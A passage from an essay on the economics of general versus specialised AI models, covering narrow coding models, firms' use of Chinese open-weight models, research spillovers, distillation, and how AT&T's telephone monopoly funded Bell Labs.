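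Suppose the estimates are right, all calls are of similar length, and small models handle 60 percent of them at a twentieth of the cost. Customers would then spend 57 percent less, but 93 percent of what they still spent would go to the large model's supplier, so supplying the small models would earn little.

Companies that sell programming tools have trained their own models. Cursor's *Composer* (2025) described its coding model as four times as fast as models of similar ability, though Cursor's own chart placed the best general models of the day above it. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-1.5* (2025) reported a model that produced text 13 times as fast as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test built from real software projects, Cognition's model solved about 40 percent of the problems and Claude about 44 percent. Programmers waiting for an answer will often accept a score four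 points lower for that much speed. Both companies were reporting on their own products, but neither claimed that its narrow model was the best available, which makes the trade of quality for speed easier to believe.

Cognition, like Harvey, avoided paying for pretraining by starting from an open-weight model. This has become a common way to make a narrow product, and the model is often Chinese. Two committees of the US House of Representatives investigated US companies' use of Chinese models in November 2026. In their report, they named Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, the owner of Cursor (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

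IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, Alibaba's model family, on servers in the United States. One version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. At that volume, saving one cent per summary would come to about $900,000 a year, not far below the $1.1 million estimated earlier for the chips that Harvey used in two months of training. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operation. Neither company had paid the Chinese developers.

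The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes the trend to low cost, freedom to customise, and performance close to the frontier, and finds that no American open-weight model matches the combination. The committee's chairman wants American companies to stop depending on these models, so he has no motive to overstate their strengths. But the report is poor evidence for narrow models, because Qwen is a general model that Alibaba paid to develop. Airbnb gets a cheap narrow product because Alibaba has already covered the large fixed cost. DoorDash told investigators that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, which suggests that adapting a model ties a company to it.

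### The case for specialisation in 2026

Two papers from 2026 argue that the field should turn towards specialists. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, want researchers to give up AGI as a goal and judge systems by how fast they learn new and useful tasks. They regard even human intelligence as specialised. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but he plays badly compared with an ordinary chess program.

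Their mathematical argument rests on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method is best for every possible problem, because a method's gains on some problems are offset by losses on others when averaged over all of them. They also argue that a system with a fixed amount of energy has less for each task as it takes on more tasks.

The theorem is sound, but it has little bearing on the tasks that companies pay for, which are a tiny and closely related part of all conceivable problems. Contract review, translation and bookkeeping all draw on the same knowledge of language. A general model learns that knowledge once, so the resources it has for each task need not shrink in proportion to the number of tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure. They warn of *negative transfer*, in which unrelated tasks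 compete for capacity in the same network and the model gets worse at each. How often that happens at the scale of a frontier model is an empirical question, and the paper offers no new measurements of it.

They propose that systems acquire generic knowledge from large amounts of unlabelled data and then adapt quickly to particular tasks. This concedes a good deal to the case for general models, because a company that did this would still pay for a general system before it had a product.

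In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the giant model with "societies" of small models, each with perhaps 3 to 32 billion parameters and trained on carefully chosen material from one field. A light general-purpose model would split up a question about a new drug, for example, send the parts to specialist models in law and biochemistry, and combine their answers. Only the specialist models needed for a question would run, so each answer should use far less energy. Some of these models could run on a phone.

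Much of the case for specialist models depends on running costs, which reasoning models have greatly raised. There is solid support for this part of the case, and for the claim that a small model trained on clean, well-chosen text can beat a larger one trained on a noisy mixture. The claim that a society of specialists could outperform giant models in every field is a conjecture. Belova and colleagues themselves say that good text alone often fails to give a small model deep reasoning. They propose adding knowledge graphs, which are explicit maps of each field's concepts, and generating exercises from them. Somebody would have to build and maintain a separate graph for medicine, law and each other field, so every use would again have its own development costs, which general models were supposed to avoid.

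The plan also requires problems that divide cleanly into separate parts. Hanson quotes one critic of the 2019 forecast who argued that many complex tasks do not, and that combining separate modules to do well at new tasks would itself require a broad understanding of the world. If so, the "light" model at the front will need that understanding, which will make it too broad to be light.

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) test part of this idea in *Economy of Minds*. They created agents with limited roles, such as planning or checking, or with access to only one tool. At each step the agents bid for the right to act. The winner paid its bid to the agent that had acted before it, so agents that left the work in a promising state made money. The system removed bankrupt agents and made slightly altered copies of rich ones.

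On questions about company filings, the trained group scored 60 percent, against 45 percent for a single agent with all four tools. On competition mathematics, the group averaged 43.9 percent across runs, clearly worse than the single agent's 51.9 percent. The paper's headline result of 57.0 percent comes from the group's best run. In chip design, where the score is energy multiplied by delay and lower is better, the group scored 39.3 and a single agent scored 43.1. A method that other researchers had designed specifically for this problem scored 80.2.

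All the agents in a group used the same unmodified general model and differed only in their instructions. The experiment therefore gives some support to dividing labour among bounded roles, as Drexler expected, but it doesn't support training narrow models for those roles. In the only task that included a system built for it, a general model with no special training beat that system by a wide margin.

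### Where narrow systems still lead

Language models are weakest at the work furthest from language, such as controlling robots. Testers have only recently begun to measure how well general models do this. After a trial with physical robot arms, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, introduced a preview of a test in which general models control a simulated humanoid, the Unitree G1, in ten household and industrial tasks.

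Anthropic's tests suggest a division of labour between general and narrow models. General models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints directly, but they could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a controller already trained for movement. Anthropic concluded that the frontier models of the time could not control a humanoid robot without such a controller, although newer models had made real gains. These controllers can take very little computing to train. *nanoG1*, one developer's walking controller for the same type of robot, learned to coordinate 29 joints from scratch in 58.9 seconds on a single chip, down from 6.1 hours for the first version. Most of the speedup came from specialising the simulator and the training method for this one robot, which nobody could do for a model that has to do everything.

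Protein structure prediction is the favourite example of advocates of specialisation, including Goldfeder and colleagues. In a blind contest in 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted the positions of a protein's main atoms with a typical error of about 1 ångström, less than the width of an atom, while the next best method had an error of nearly 3 ångströms. The contest shows how much a concentrated effort can achieve, but it doesn't compare AlphaFold with a general model, because the rival methods were also specialised. AlphaFold's lead has lasted partly because protein data are so unlike text. Its designers built facts about geometry and evolution into the network, which don't help with tasks such as drafting a contract.

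Weather forecasting is similar. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) describes GraphCast, a network trained on about forty years of weather records. GraphCast takes the state of the atmosphere at more than a million points, predicts the state six hours later, and repeats this step to forecast ten days ahead. It beat the leading conventional forecast on 90 percent of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on one chip. A general model can call such a system when a user asks about the weather, and its maker would gain very little by training it to produce the forecast itself.

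## Who keeps the gains from general research

A general system can work well and still lose money for the firm that built it, because other firms may get most of the benefit. The break-even rule has so far assumed that the firm keeps everything the system saves. Economists have doubted that assumption about research since the 1950s, especially for research with many possible uses.

### Why firms spend too little

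Richard Nelson, an economist then at the RAND Corporation, argued in *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959) that firms with many product lines should have the best reason to pay for basic research. Such research often turns up something other than what the researchers were looking for, and the discovery may be useful only in an industry where their employer sells nothing. At the chemical company DuPont, researchers studying long molecules noticed that a rod dipped into a molten polymer drew out a fine thread. The project then focused on threads and produced nylon. Makers of textiles, cars and military equipment came to use it, and DuPont operated in all three industries. A company with a single product would have had to patent the discovery and look for buyers.

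Almost half a century later, Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, stood by most of this but thought he had treated uncertainty too neatly. In many real projects, nobody had imagined the path the work would take, so nobody could have given it a probability. The same problem applies to p, the chance of success in the break-even rule, so a manager who puts p at one in four is mostly guessing.

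In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) reached a similar conclusion by treating research as the production of information. Research is risky, and a firm cannot insure it, because a researcher insured against failure would have less reason to succeed. A large corporation can insure itself by running many projects that are each small compared with its revenue. Training a frontier model may cost too much for this to work.

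Information is also hard to sell. Buyers cannot judge its value until they have it, and then they no longer need to pay. A buyer who does pay can reproduce the information at little cost and compete with the seller. Patents help only in part. If a laboratory finds that a metal resists great heat, it may be able to charge firms that use the metal, but it can hardly charge a chemist who hears the news and tests related metals. Arrow concluded that firms would underinvest most in basic research, since its results are useful mainly for further research.

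Arrow also compared what an invention is worth to a monopolist with what it is worth to an inventor who licenses it to a competitive industry. Suppose customers buy 100 − P units of a product at price P, and an invention cuts the cost of a unit from 60 to 40. If the industry is competitive, firms sell 40 units at cost before the invention, so the inventor can charge them a royalty of 20 on each and earn 800. If a monopolist controls the industry, it sells 20 units at 80 before the invention, for a profit of 400, and 30 units at 70 afterward, for a profit of 900. The monopolist gains only 500, because part of the new profit replaces profit it already had.

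Arrow's analysis, in which the monopolist always has the weaker incentive to invent, assumes that nobody else can invent in its market. If a newcomer might invent first, the monopolist could lose its existing profit anyway, so it has much less reason to hold back. A company with a profitable narrow product may therefore delay building a general system that would replace that product until a rival seems likely to build one.

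The break-even rule can take account of lost gains with one more term. Let s be the share of the saving that the firm keeps, while the rest goes to customers and other firms. Trying to build a general system is then worthwhile when

**N > F / (p × s × (c − a))**

In the earlier hypothetical example of a $200 million system with a one in four chance of working, a firm that keeps the whole saving needs 100 uses to break even. If it keeps half (s = 0.5), it needs 200. The threshold for society is still 100, because savings count no matter who receives them. A system with 150 uses would therefore be worth building, but a firm that expects to keep half of the gain would turn it down, which economists call underinvestment.

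### Why some firms pay anyway

The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg asked in 1990 why firms do basic research with their own money. AcaWiki's *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* summarises his answers. Established firms can wait a long time for a return. Some basic discoveries, including a few that won Nobel Prizes, were accidents in the course of applied work, so nobody decided to fund them as basic research. A government that is the only buyer in a market may take good science as a sign that a supplier is competent. Taking part in research may also be the best way for a firm to keep up with other researchers' work.

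Cohen and Levinthal built a theory on this last reason in *Innovation and Learning* (1989). Published research is free to read, but a firm needs experts to recognise what is useful and apply it. Economists call this ability *absorptive capacity*, and a firm acquires it largely by doing its own research.

Suppose other people's research contains ideas worth $1 billion to a firm. Without researchers, the firm can capture 5 percent of that value, and with a $60 million research group it can capture 15 percent. The group brings in an extra $100 million even if it never discovers anything. If the outside ideas were worth only $200 million, the same group would bring in $20 million, less than it costs. Spillovers can therefore encourage research, though they are usually expected to discourage it. Aghion and Jaravel observe in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth* that spillovers can make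 each firm's research more worthwhile when other firms do research too. Harvey's use of Kimi K3 is a small example of in-house expertise helping a firm use outside work. Any law firm could have downloaded the same weights, but few employ people who could have trained them further.

A firm may also profit from an invention it cannot protect if it owns the other things needed to sell it, which Teece calls *complementary assets* in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*. These include the downstream assets described earlier, such as factories and sales staff, as well as related technologies and repair services. An inventor that lacks them can lose its market to other firms. EMI, a British company better known for records, invented the CAT scanner, which combines X-rays into cross-sectional images of the body. It began selling the scanner in the United States in 1973, but lost its lead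 within six years and had left the business by the eighth, as late entrants took over the market. Royal Crown, a small drinks company, introduced the first diet cola, and Coca-Cola and Pepsi followed almost at once.

Teece distinguishes inventions with tight protection, such as Coca-Cola's secret formula, from those with loose protection, such as the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method that anyone can use once it is known. An inventor with tight protection has time to acquire complementary assets. With loose protection, the profit tends to go to whoever already has those assets, provided they are hard to buy or rent. Unwritten knowledge is harder to copy than a formula because someone who has it must usually demonstrate it.

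### When suppliers and users wait for each other

Teece (2018) argues in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy* that the pioneers of a *general-purpose technology* typically keep only a tiny fraction of its value. He uses the definition that Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg proposed in 1995, under which such a technology has uses in many industries, keeps improving, and helps its users invent products of their own. The laser had no obvious application when it was invented around 1960, and most of the firms that now profit from lasers in shops, hospitals and telephone networks had nothing to do with inventing it.

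Bresnahan and Trajtenberg saw that the supplier's investment and its users' investments depend on each other. Better chips are worth designing only if firms will build better products around them, and firms will design those products only if they expect better chips. Suppose it costs a supplier 60 to improve its technology, and it costs each of ten users 6 to develop a product for the improved version. If they all invest, the products create a value of 200. The supplier gets half of that, for a net gain of 40, and each user gets 10, for a net gain of 4. Any of them that invests alone loses its whole investment. So if each expects the others to wait, none will invest, even though they would all gain by investing together.

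Better coordination would solve that problem, but the supplier might still receive too little of the gain to invest. Suppose the improvement costs 110. The whole undertaking then costs 170 and is still worth 200, but the supplier would receive only 100, so it will not invest even if all ten users have promised to. It would have to charge more or find someone else to share the cost.

A single large, demanding buyer can help with coordination, and Teece gives the US Defense Department as an example. A supplier can also build the first applications itself, as the labs did when they launched legal products in 2026. This shows customers what the technology can do and gives the supplier a larger share of the gain. But it may also discourage downstream firms from developing products, since their supplier might sell similar ones a year later.

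### Evidence from companies

Nelson's expectation about firms with many product lines has some support in French data. *Back to Basics* (Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde, 2013) combined a government survey of research spending with records of the industries in which each firm or its business group was active, yielding 13,708 yearly observations from 2000 to 2006. On average, a firm's spending on basic research was 6 percent of its spending on applied research, and nearly three quarters of firms did no basic research.

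Firms active in more industries did more basic research relative to applied research, even compared with firms of the same size. Each additional industry was associated with a rise of 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points in the ratio of basic to applied spending. The paper's text gives a rise of 3 points, but that estimate is for the logarithm of the number of industries, and implies a rise of about 2 points for a firm that goes from one industry to two. Either rise is substantial, since the average ratio was 6 percent.

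Causation could also run the other way, with research leading firms into new industries. To check, the researchers used the fact that French governments had merged unrelated state-owned firms into large conglomerates before privatisation began in the late 1980s. Firms that the state had partly or wholly owned in 1986 were still active in about 1.2 more industries than others in the 2000s. Using only this difference, the researchers estimated an effect of 2.0 to 2.3 points per industry. The estimate is sound if state ownership affected later research only through the mergers, but that is doubtful because formerly state-owned firms might have kept their laboratories as well as their subsidiaries.

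Akcigit and colleagues calculate that firms fail to capture 89 percent of the spillovers from basic research to other industries. They derived this figure from the number of industries firms are in, without measuring the losses directly. They divided the economy into ten industries and found that the average firm was active in about two. If a discovery made in one of that firm's industries also proves useful in one of the other nine, there is an eight in nine chance that the firm does no business there. The figure leaves out what a firm could earn by licensing.

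Their model of the whole economy also suggests that total research spending is not far from the best level, but that too little goes to basic research and too much to applied research, because firms compete to take over one another's products. If that is right, a tax credit for all research would mostly pay for more applied research.

Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2017), in a paper also called *Back to Basics*, studied 4,736 firms in the United States from 1980 to 2006. Firms that made more use of their own science, as measured by patents citing their own scientific publications, invested more in research. Research also added more to a firm's value when the firm used it itself. These findings are consistent with the view that corporate scientists must keep showing that their work helps the firm's main business.

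A leak to a direct rival does more harm than a leak to a firm in another industry, because the rival can use the discovery to take the firm's existing sales rather than just profit from an opportunity the firm missed. In the model in *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2020), a firm adds research until the cost of a little more equals what it saves on the firm's own inventions, minus the profit lost to better-equipped rivals. The paper also examines 3,807 American manufacturing firms between 1980 and 2015, treating a citation in a rival's patent as a sign that the rival had used the firm's science. Firms published more when their own patents used the work and less when rivals' patents did. Over the period, use by rivals grew faster than use by the firms themselves.

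Arora and colleagues do not claim that rivals' use caused firms to cut back. Still, firms' research fell as rivals' interest in it rose, whereas a promising field should attract more of both. A more serious weakness is that publication counts cannot distinguish a firm that keeps its discoveries secret from one that has stopped making them.

Spending figures avoid that problem and also show a decline. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018), in *A theory of the US innovation ecosystem*, report that basic and applied research fell from 28 percent of American corporate R&D spending in 1985 to less than 20 percent in 2015, while development's share rose. They offer another explanation, which is that universities and start-ups were producing so many inventions that large firms could buy or license what they needed. Both explanations may be true, because a firm has less reason to pay for research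 if its rivals can use the results or if it can get inventions elsewhere.

### Selling answers without handing over the model

AI labs once published much of their best work, including the transformer, but they now keep more of it secret. OpenAI disclosed the size of GPT-3 in 2020 but withheld the size of GPT-4 in 2023. Secrecy lets a lab keep a larger share of the gains from its research, but it also leaves every lab with fewer outside ideas to learn from, and several labs may pay to discover the same thing.

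Staff who leave a lab can take much of its research knowledge with them. Arrow named the movement of employees between firms as one way information spreads. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI. A researcher who changes jobs may leave every file behind and still remember which expensive experiments failed. A lab can pay people more to stay, but then they get part of the gain from the research.

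Unlike the sellers of information Arrow described, a lab can keep a model's weights on its own computers and sell only the answers. Customers can try the model before they pay, without ever receiving what they would need to run it themselves. But Arrow warned that any productive use of information reveals some of it, and a model's answers reveal a good deal of it.

Distillation takes advantage of this. A developer writes a large number of questions, collects a stronger model's answers, discards the bad ones, and trains a weaker model to produce the rest. If the developer has full access to the stronger model, it can also copy the probability that the model gives to every possible next word. The training then minimises

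−Σ tᵢ log qᵢ

where tᵢ is the stronger model's probability for word i and qᵢ is the weaker model's. The sum is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. If the stronger model gives "liable" a probability of 0.6 and "responsible" 0.3, the weaker model learns that both words would do, which a single written answer would not show. Outsiders usually see only the written answers, so they need more examples. They still avoid much of the cost of finding out what a good answer looks like.

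Chemical companies faced a similar danger but had a better defence. Many petrochemical processes depend on a catalyst, and a company that licenses such a process can make its customers promise not to analyse the catalyst. According to Teece, customers who break the promise gain little, because the analysis does not reveal how to make the catalyst, and the supplier can cut them off. OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict the use of their models' answers for building competing models, but a developer that breaks those terms can keep using the answers it has collected after the lab closes its account.

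On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal. Developers often distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run, but the American complaint is about copying another company's model.

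It is less clear how much the copying has helped. Reuters cites an unnamed US official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The second view seems more plausible, since a developer still needs a capable base model and a lot of compute to make much use of another model's answers. If the accusation is correct, though, some of the value that American labs paid to create has also reached American customers through Chinese models, such as those that Harvey and Airbnb adapted.

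### What a few months' lead is worth

A lab that cannot prevent copying may still recover its costs before the copies arrive. Suppose that a model can be sold for T months before newer models make it obsolete, and that rivals need L months to match it. Once they do, competition cuts the lab's monthly earnings to a fraction r of what they were. If earnings are otherwise steady, the share that the lab keeps is

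s = (L + r(T − L)) / T

The table is based on the assumptions that the model sells for twelve months and that its earnings fall to a fifth of their previous level after rivals catch up. The last column applies the break-even rule to the resulting share, using the same hypothetical costs as before.

| Lead, in months | Share kept (s) | Uses needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 500 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 250 |
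| 6 | 0.6 | 167 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 125 |
| 12 | 1.0 | 100 |

A six-month lead is worth a lot in this example, even if copying is cheap. If copies then wiped out the lab's earnings (r = 0), the lab would still get half of the total. The lead is worth less if sales grow quickly, because more of the money comes after rivals have caught up.

Faster progress can let a lab keep a larger share of the gain from each model and still make it harder for the lab to cover its costs. If newer models made this one obsolete after six months instead of twelve, a copy that took six months would arrive too late to matter, and the lab would keep all of the gain. But it would collect only six months of full earnings, compared with the equivalent of 7.2 months over the longer life, and it would have to pay for a new model twice as often.

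A lab's lead lasts longer when customers are slow to switch. DoorDash estimated that replacing one embedded model could take six months, which suggests that a rival with an equally good model may have to wait for much of its revenue. If rivals match a model after three months and customers take another six to switch, the lab's effective lead is nine months, and the number of uses it needs falls from 250 to 125. Labs therefore have a reason to spend money on connections to office software and on sales staff, even though neither improves their models.

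A lab can also keep its best model to itself. Copiers then have none of its answers to train on, and the lab can still use the model to write its own software and speed up its own research. The drawback, which Arrow saw for information in general, is that the firm that owns the information may not be the one that can use it best.

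## How a telephone monopoly paid for Bell Labs

Until 1984, AT&T ran most of the American telephone system and could put much of its own research to use. Its subsidiary Western Electric made the equipment, its local operating companies bought it, and from 1925 its laboratory, Bell Labs, worked for both. Researchers at Bell Labs invented the transistor and the solar cell, and developed information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels. Telephone subscribers paid for this research, and most of them had no other telephone company to choose, so few companies could fund a laboratory the same way.

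### From the telephone bill to the laboratory

According to the encyclopedia entry *Bell Labs*, Western Electric paid the Bell Labs staff who developed products for it to make, while AT&T paid for research and for systems engineering, the planning of the network as a whole. AT&T raised this money by charging most of the operating companies a share of their revenue. State regulators approved the charge, as the National Research Council's *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006) explains, and the operating companies recovered it through customers' monthly bills.

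Regulation also removed much of the usual pressure to cut research. Under rate-of-return regulation, a company may set prices high enough to cover its expenses and earn a permitted profit on its capital:

permitted revenue = expenses + (permitted rate of return × capital)

Suppose a telephone company has $1 billion of capital, a permitted return of 7 percent, and expenses of $400 million, including $10 million for research. Its customers pay $470 million and its profit is $70 million. If it stops doing research, its expenses fall to $390 million, its permitted revenue falls to $460 million, and its profit is still $70 million. An unregulated firm with the same sales would have kept the $10 million. Regulators take time to adjust prices, so a regulated company can keep a saving for a while, but it has much less reason to look for one. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger,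 Fackler and colleagues, 2017) accordingly finds that AT&T had little incentive to reduce its research.

AT&T also had less to gain from success, since regulators would eventually pass an invention's savings on to subscribers too. The company could still hope to earn a return on a bigger network and to win goodwill in Washington. Subscribers bore most of F, the development cost in the break-even rule, whether a project succeeded or failed.

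The law does not seem to have required AT&T to spend a fixed share of its revenue on research, though a common story says it did. State regulators permitted a charge that AT&T wanted to make. The 1956 antitrust settlement, where such a requirement would most likely appear, had two main provisions, and neither concerned research spending. The story may have arisen partly because the spending was so steady. From 1966 to 1982, the Bell System spent 2 to 3 percent of its revenue on research and development almost every year. AT&T's annual reports show a steady 0.5 percent for 1949 to 1960, but that figure may leave out Bell Labs and Western Electric, so comparing the two periods doesn't show that the share rose.

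Most of this money went to development. *Bell Labs Won't Have to Share Ideas as Much*, an account from around the time of the breakup, puts the laboratory's staff at more than 25,000 in 1982, and MIT Technology Review gives figures for the late 1990s. Comparing these figures with counts from the other sources shows that few of the staff did research.

| Period | All staff | Researchers | Share | Sources |
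|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 12,000 | about 1,000 | 8 percent | Watzinger and colleagues; National Research Council |
| 1981–82 | over 25,000 | about 1,200 | 5 percent | *Bell Labs Won't Have to Share Ideas as Much*; National Research Council |
| Late 1990s | about 24,000 | about 1,300 | 5 percent | MIT Technology Review |

If a researcher cost about as much as a developer, research took between 10 and 25 cents of every $100 that the Bell System earned. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because physicists need expensive equipment, but AT&T's subscribers would hardly have noticed the cost. About 3,300 Bell Labs employees had doctorates in 1982, far more than the number of researchers, so many people trained in research must have worked on development.

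### From a telephone amplifier to a general technology

A telephone signal weakens as it travels, and a call across the continent had to cover about 3,000 miles. In the 1910s, AT&T began developing vacuum-tube amplifiers to boost the signal. They worked, but they used a lot of power and burned out. A solid device with no filament to burn out would have been worth a great deal to the company, even if nobody else bought one.

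*Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money* (Riordan, 2010) describes how Bell Labs got from this need to the transistor. Mervin Kelly, who became the laboratory's president, let his best scientists choose their own research as long as it might improve communications. William Shockley's group had tried and failed to make an amplifier in which an electric field controlled the current through a semiconductor. In early 1946, Shockley asked a new colleague, John Bardeen, to find out why. Bardeen suggested that electrons trapped at the surface of the material were blocking the field. He and Walter Brattain then studied the physics of such surfaces for more than a year, until they learned from a chance discovery in November 1947 how to build a working transistor.

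Bardeen and Brattain's work was clearly basic research, but AT&T already knew how it would use a successful result, so it could justify the expense without foreseeing the computer. Unlike the inventor in Bresnahan's model, it also did not have to search for a first customer, because Western Electric made more than 90 percent of American telephone equipment and sold it to the Bell System's own operating companies.

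Even so, moving results into production was hard. Kelly stationed Bell Labs engineers inside some Western Electric plants, including the one in Allentown, Pennsylvania, that made semiconductor devices. By 1982, about 30 percent of the laboratory's staff worked at seven such plants. Fairchild Semiconductor, which sold the first commercial silicon microchips in 1961, had similar trouble getting ideas out of its laboratory. When Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore left Fairchild to found Intel, they put research and development inside the production units instead of setting up a separate research laboratory.

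The Bell System could use only part of what its researchers invented. A federal investigation in 1934 found that it owned or controlled 9,255 patents but used only 4,225 of the inventions. The transistor also had many more uses than AT&T could pursue, and the company decided to share it. In April 1952, more than 100 people from 40 companies attended a nine-day symposium on the technology, which included a tour of the Allentown plant. A licence required a $25,000 advance on royalties.

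AT&T was facing an antitrust suit at the time and did not want to draw attention to its power by charging high prices. The Computer History Museum's *1952* gives another motive. Jack Morton, who led the effort to produce transistors in quantity, argued that Bell Labs would benefit from other companies' improvements. AT&T had hundreds of semiconductor experts and a telephone network to run, so it was very well placed to use them.

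### The patents that AT&T had to open

The Justice Department had brought the suit in January 1949. It accused AT&T of shutting competitors out of the telephone equipment market and wanted to separate Western Electric from the rest of the company. The Defense Department relied on Bell Labs for military research and lobbied hard to keep the Bell System whole, so the research helped to preserve the monopoly that paid for it. The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, and AT&T kept Western Electric.

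In return, AT&T had to license all its existing patents without royalties, license later ones at reasonable rates, and stay out of every business except telecommunications. The decree opened 7,820 patents, or 1.3 percent of all unexpired US patents. About 58 percent of them had their main use outside telecommunications, in industries where AT&T sold nothing. Before the decree, AT&T had usually charged licensees 1 to 6 percent of their sales price, and less if they offered their own patents in exchange.

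Watzinger and colleagues used the decree to measure how much the patents had held back other inventors. They counted how often other companies' later patents cited a Bell patent, a rough sign that someone had built on it. They matched 4,533 Bell patents from before 1949 with 70,180 patents from other owners that had the same publication year, technology class and number of earlier citations. From 1949 to 1954, other companies cited the two groups about equally often.

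The groups diverged in 1955, after AT&T had proposed compulsory licensing but before the decree took effect. Over the next six years, other companies cited the Bell patents 17 percent more often than the comparison implies they otherwise would have, a modest absolute increase from about 115 citations a year per thousand patents to about 135. The licensing seems to have caused this increase, because companies that gained nothing new from the decree did not cite the Bell patents more often afterward. These were General Electric, Westinghouse and RCA, which already had agreements to exchange patents with AT&T.

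Newcomers did most of the extra inventing. After the decree, individual inventors and young, small companies cited the patents 32 percent more and accounted for about 70 percent of the total increase. Larger and older companies cited them 6 percent more, too little to distinguish from no change. Former Bell employees did not drive the increase, since they and their co-inventors cited the patents less often than before.

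Almost none of the increase came from telecommunications, the industry the Justice Department had wanted to open to competition. A newcomer could now use AT&T's patents to make telephones but had almost nobody to sell them to, because the operating companies refused to connect telephones that Western Electric had not made. Teece's complementary assets were as decisive here as they had been for EMI, but here they protected the inventor.

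The transistor patents suggest that open access mattered more than a zero price. Citations to them rose by about 52 percent relative to similar patents, but the rise began in 1953, soon after AT&T started to license the technology on standard terms, and citations did not jump much further when the royalty fell to zero. No other patent is a close match for the transistor, so the timing of the rise is more reliable than the estimate of its size.

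According to the study, AT&T did not shrink its laboratory after the decree, even though it had lost any royalties from its existing patents and any chance to enter new industries. Bell Labs grew from 10,000 people in 1955 to 15,000 in 1965, while the Bell System's revenue doubled from $5.3 billion to $11 billion. The company filed only slightly fewer patents than expected from its earlier share in each field, but it moved its research toward telecommunications, the only business it could still be in. The decree therefore affected the direction of the research much more than the amount, as one would expect of a laboratory that subscribers paid for.

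### Inventions that waited

Critics of the Bell System accept that it invented a great deal but complain that it was slow to use its inventions. Butler (2010), replying to Riordan, reports that he and Stephen Adams found frequent delays while writing a history of Western Electric. A monopoly could introduce a disruptive invention gradually to ensure an adequate return on it. The National Research Council agrees that AT&T had little reason to hurry, and that it adopted some Bell Labs technologies very slowly or never.

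The answering machine is an extreme case. Clarence Hickman developed one at Bell Labs in 1934, according to *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022). AT&T's managers kept it secret because they thought that people who feared being recorded would make fewer calls. They were protecting existing profits, much as Arrow's monopolist would. Regulators could let AT&T recover its research costs, but that gave the company no reason to sell the results quickly.

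### After the breakup

The government sued again in 1974, over much the same conduct, and in January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local operating companies. From January 1, 1984, seven independent regional companies ran the local networks and could buy equipment from anyone. Western Electric's share of equipment purchases fell from 92 percent for the Bell System in 1982 to 58 percent for the regional companies and AT&T combined in 1986.

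Watzinger and Schnitzer compared technologies in which AT&T had often patented with closely related ones in which it had not. After the breakup was announced, American inventors filed 19 percent more patents a year in AT&T's fields than expected from the comparison (confidence interval 7 to 31 percent). Companies outside the old Bell System accounted for the increase. Digital electronics was also changing telecommunications in those years, and the comparison may not remove all of that effect.

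The Bell System's successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than a weighted mixture of IBM, Kodak and General Electric that had matched the Bell System's earlier record. That is a drop of 24 percent. But they filed about 16 more patents a year that later ranked in the top tenth of their field by citations. The average before the breakup was about 42 a year. Competition may have led the successors to drop weaker projects, though patent counts are a poor measure of research in physics or mathematics that nobody would patent.

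The breakup also ended the local companies' payments toward Bell Labs. AT&T kept most of the laboratory and continued to fund it from its own revenue, but now had to compete with MCI and Sprint for long-distance customers. The regional companies set up a joint laboratory, Bellcore, which had to find other supporters after they sold it. In 1995, AT&T decided to split again. Most of Bell Labs went to a new equipment maker, Lucent, and AT&T kept about a quarter of the researchers.

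These changes did not cause research to collapse immediately. According to figures collected by Michael Noll and cited by the National Research Council, the Bell System and its successors employed about 1,200 researchers in 1981, 1,920 in 1997 and 1,570 in 2001. Their spending on research and development rose from $3.2 billion in 1981 to $6 billion in 2001, but consumer prices nearly doubled over the same period, so real spending hardly changed.

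Research at Bell Labs changed before the headcount did. In the early 1990s, managers cut back on robotics and superconductivity and moved people into software and networking. The physical sciences fell from about 80 percent of research to half. About half of the researchers joined projects with business units, with deadlines and shared staff, and scores of veterans left. Lucent's head of research wanted the laboratory to make the company's own products obsolete before a competitor did, a goal that the managers who hid the answering machine would probably not have shared.

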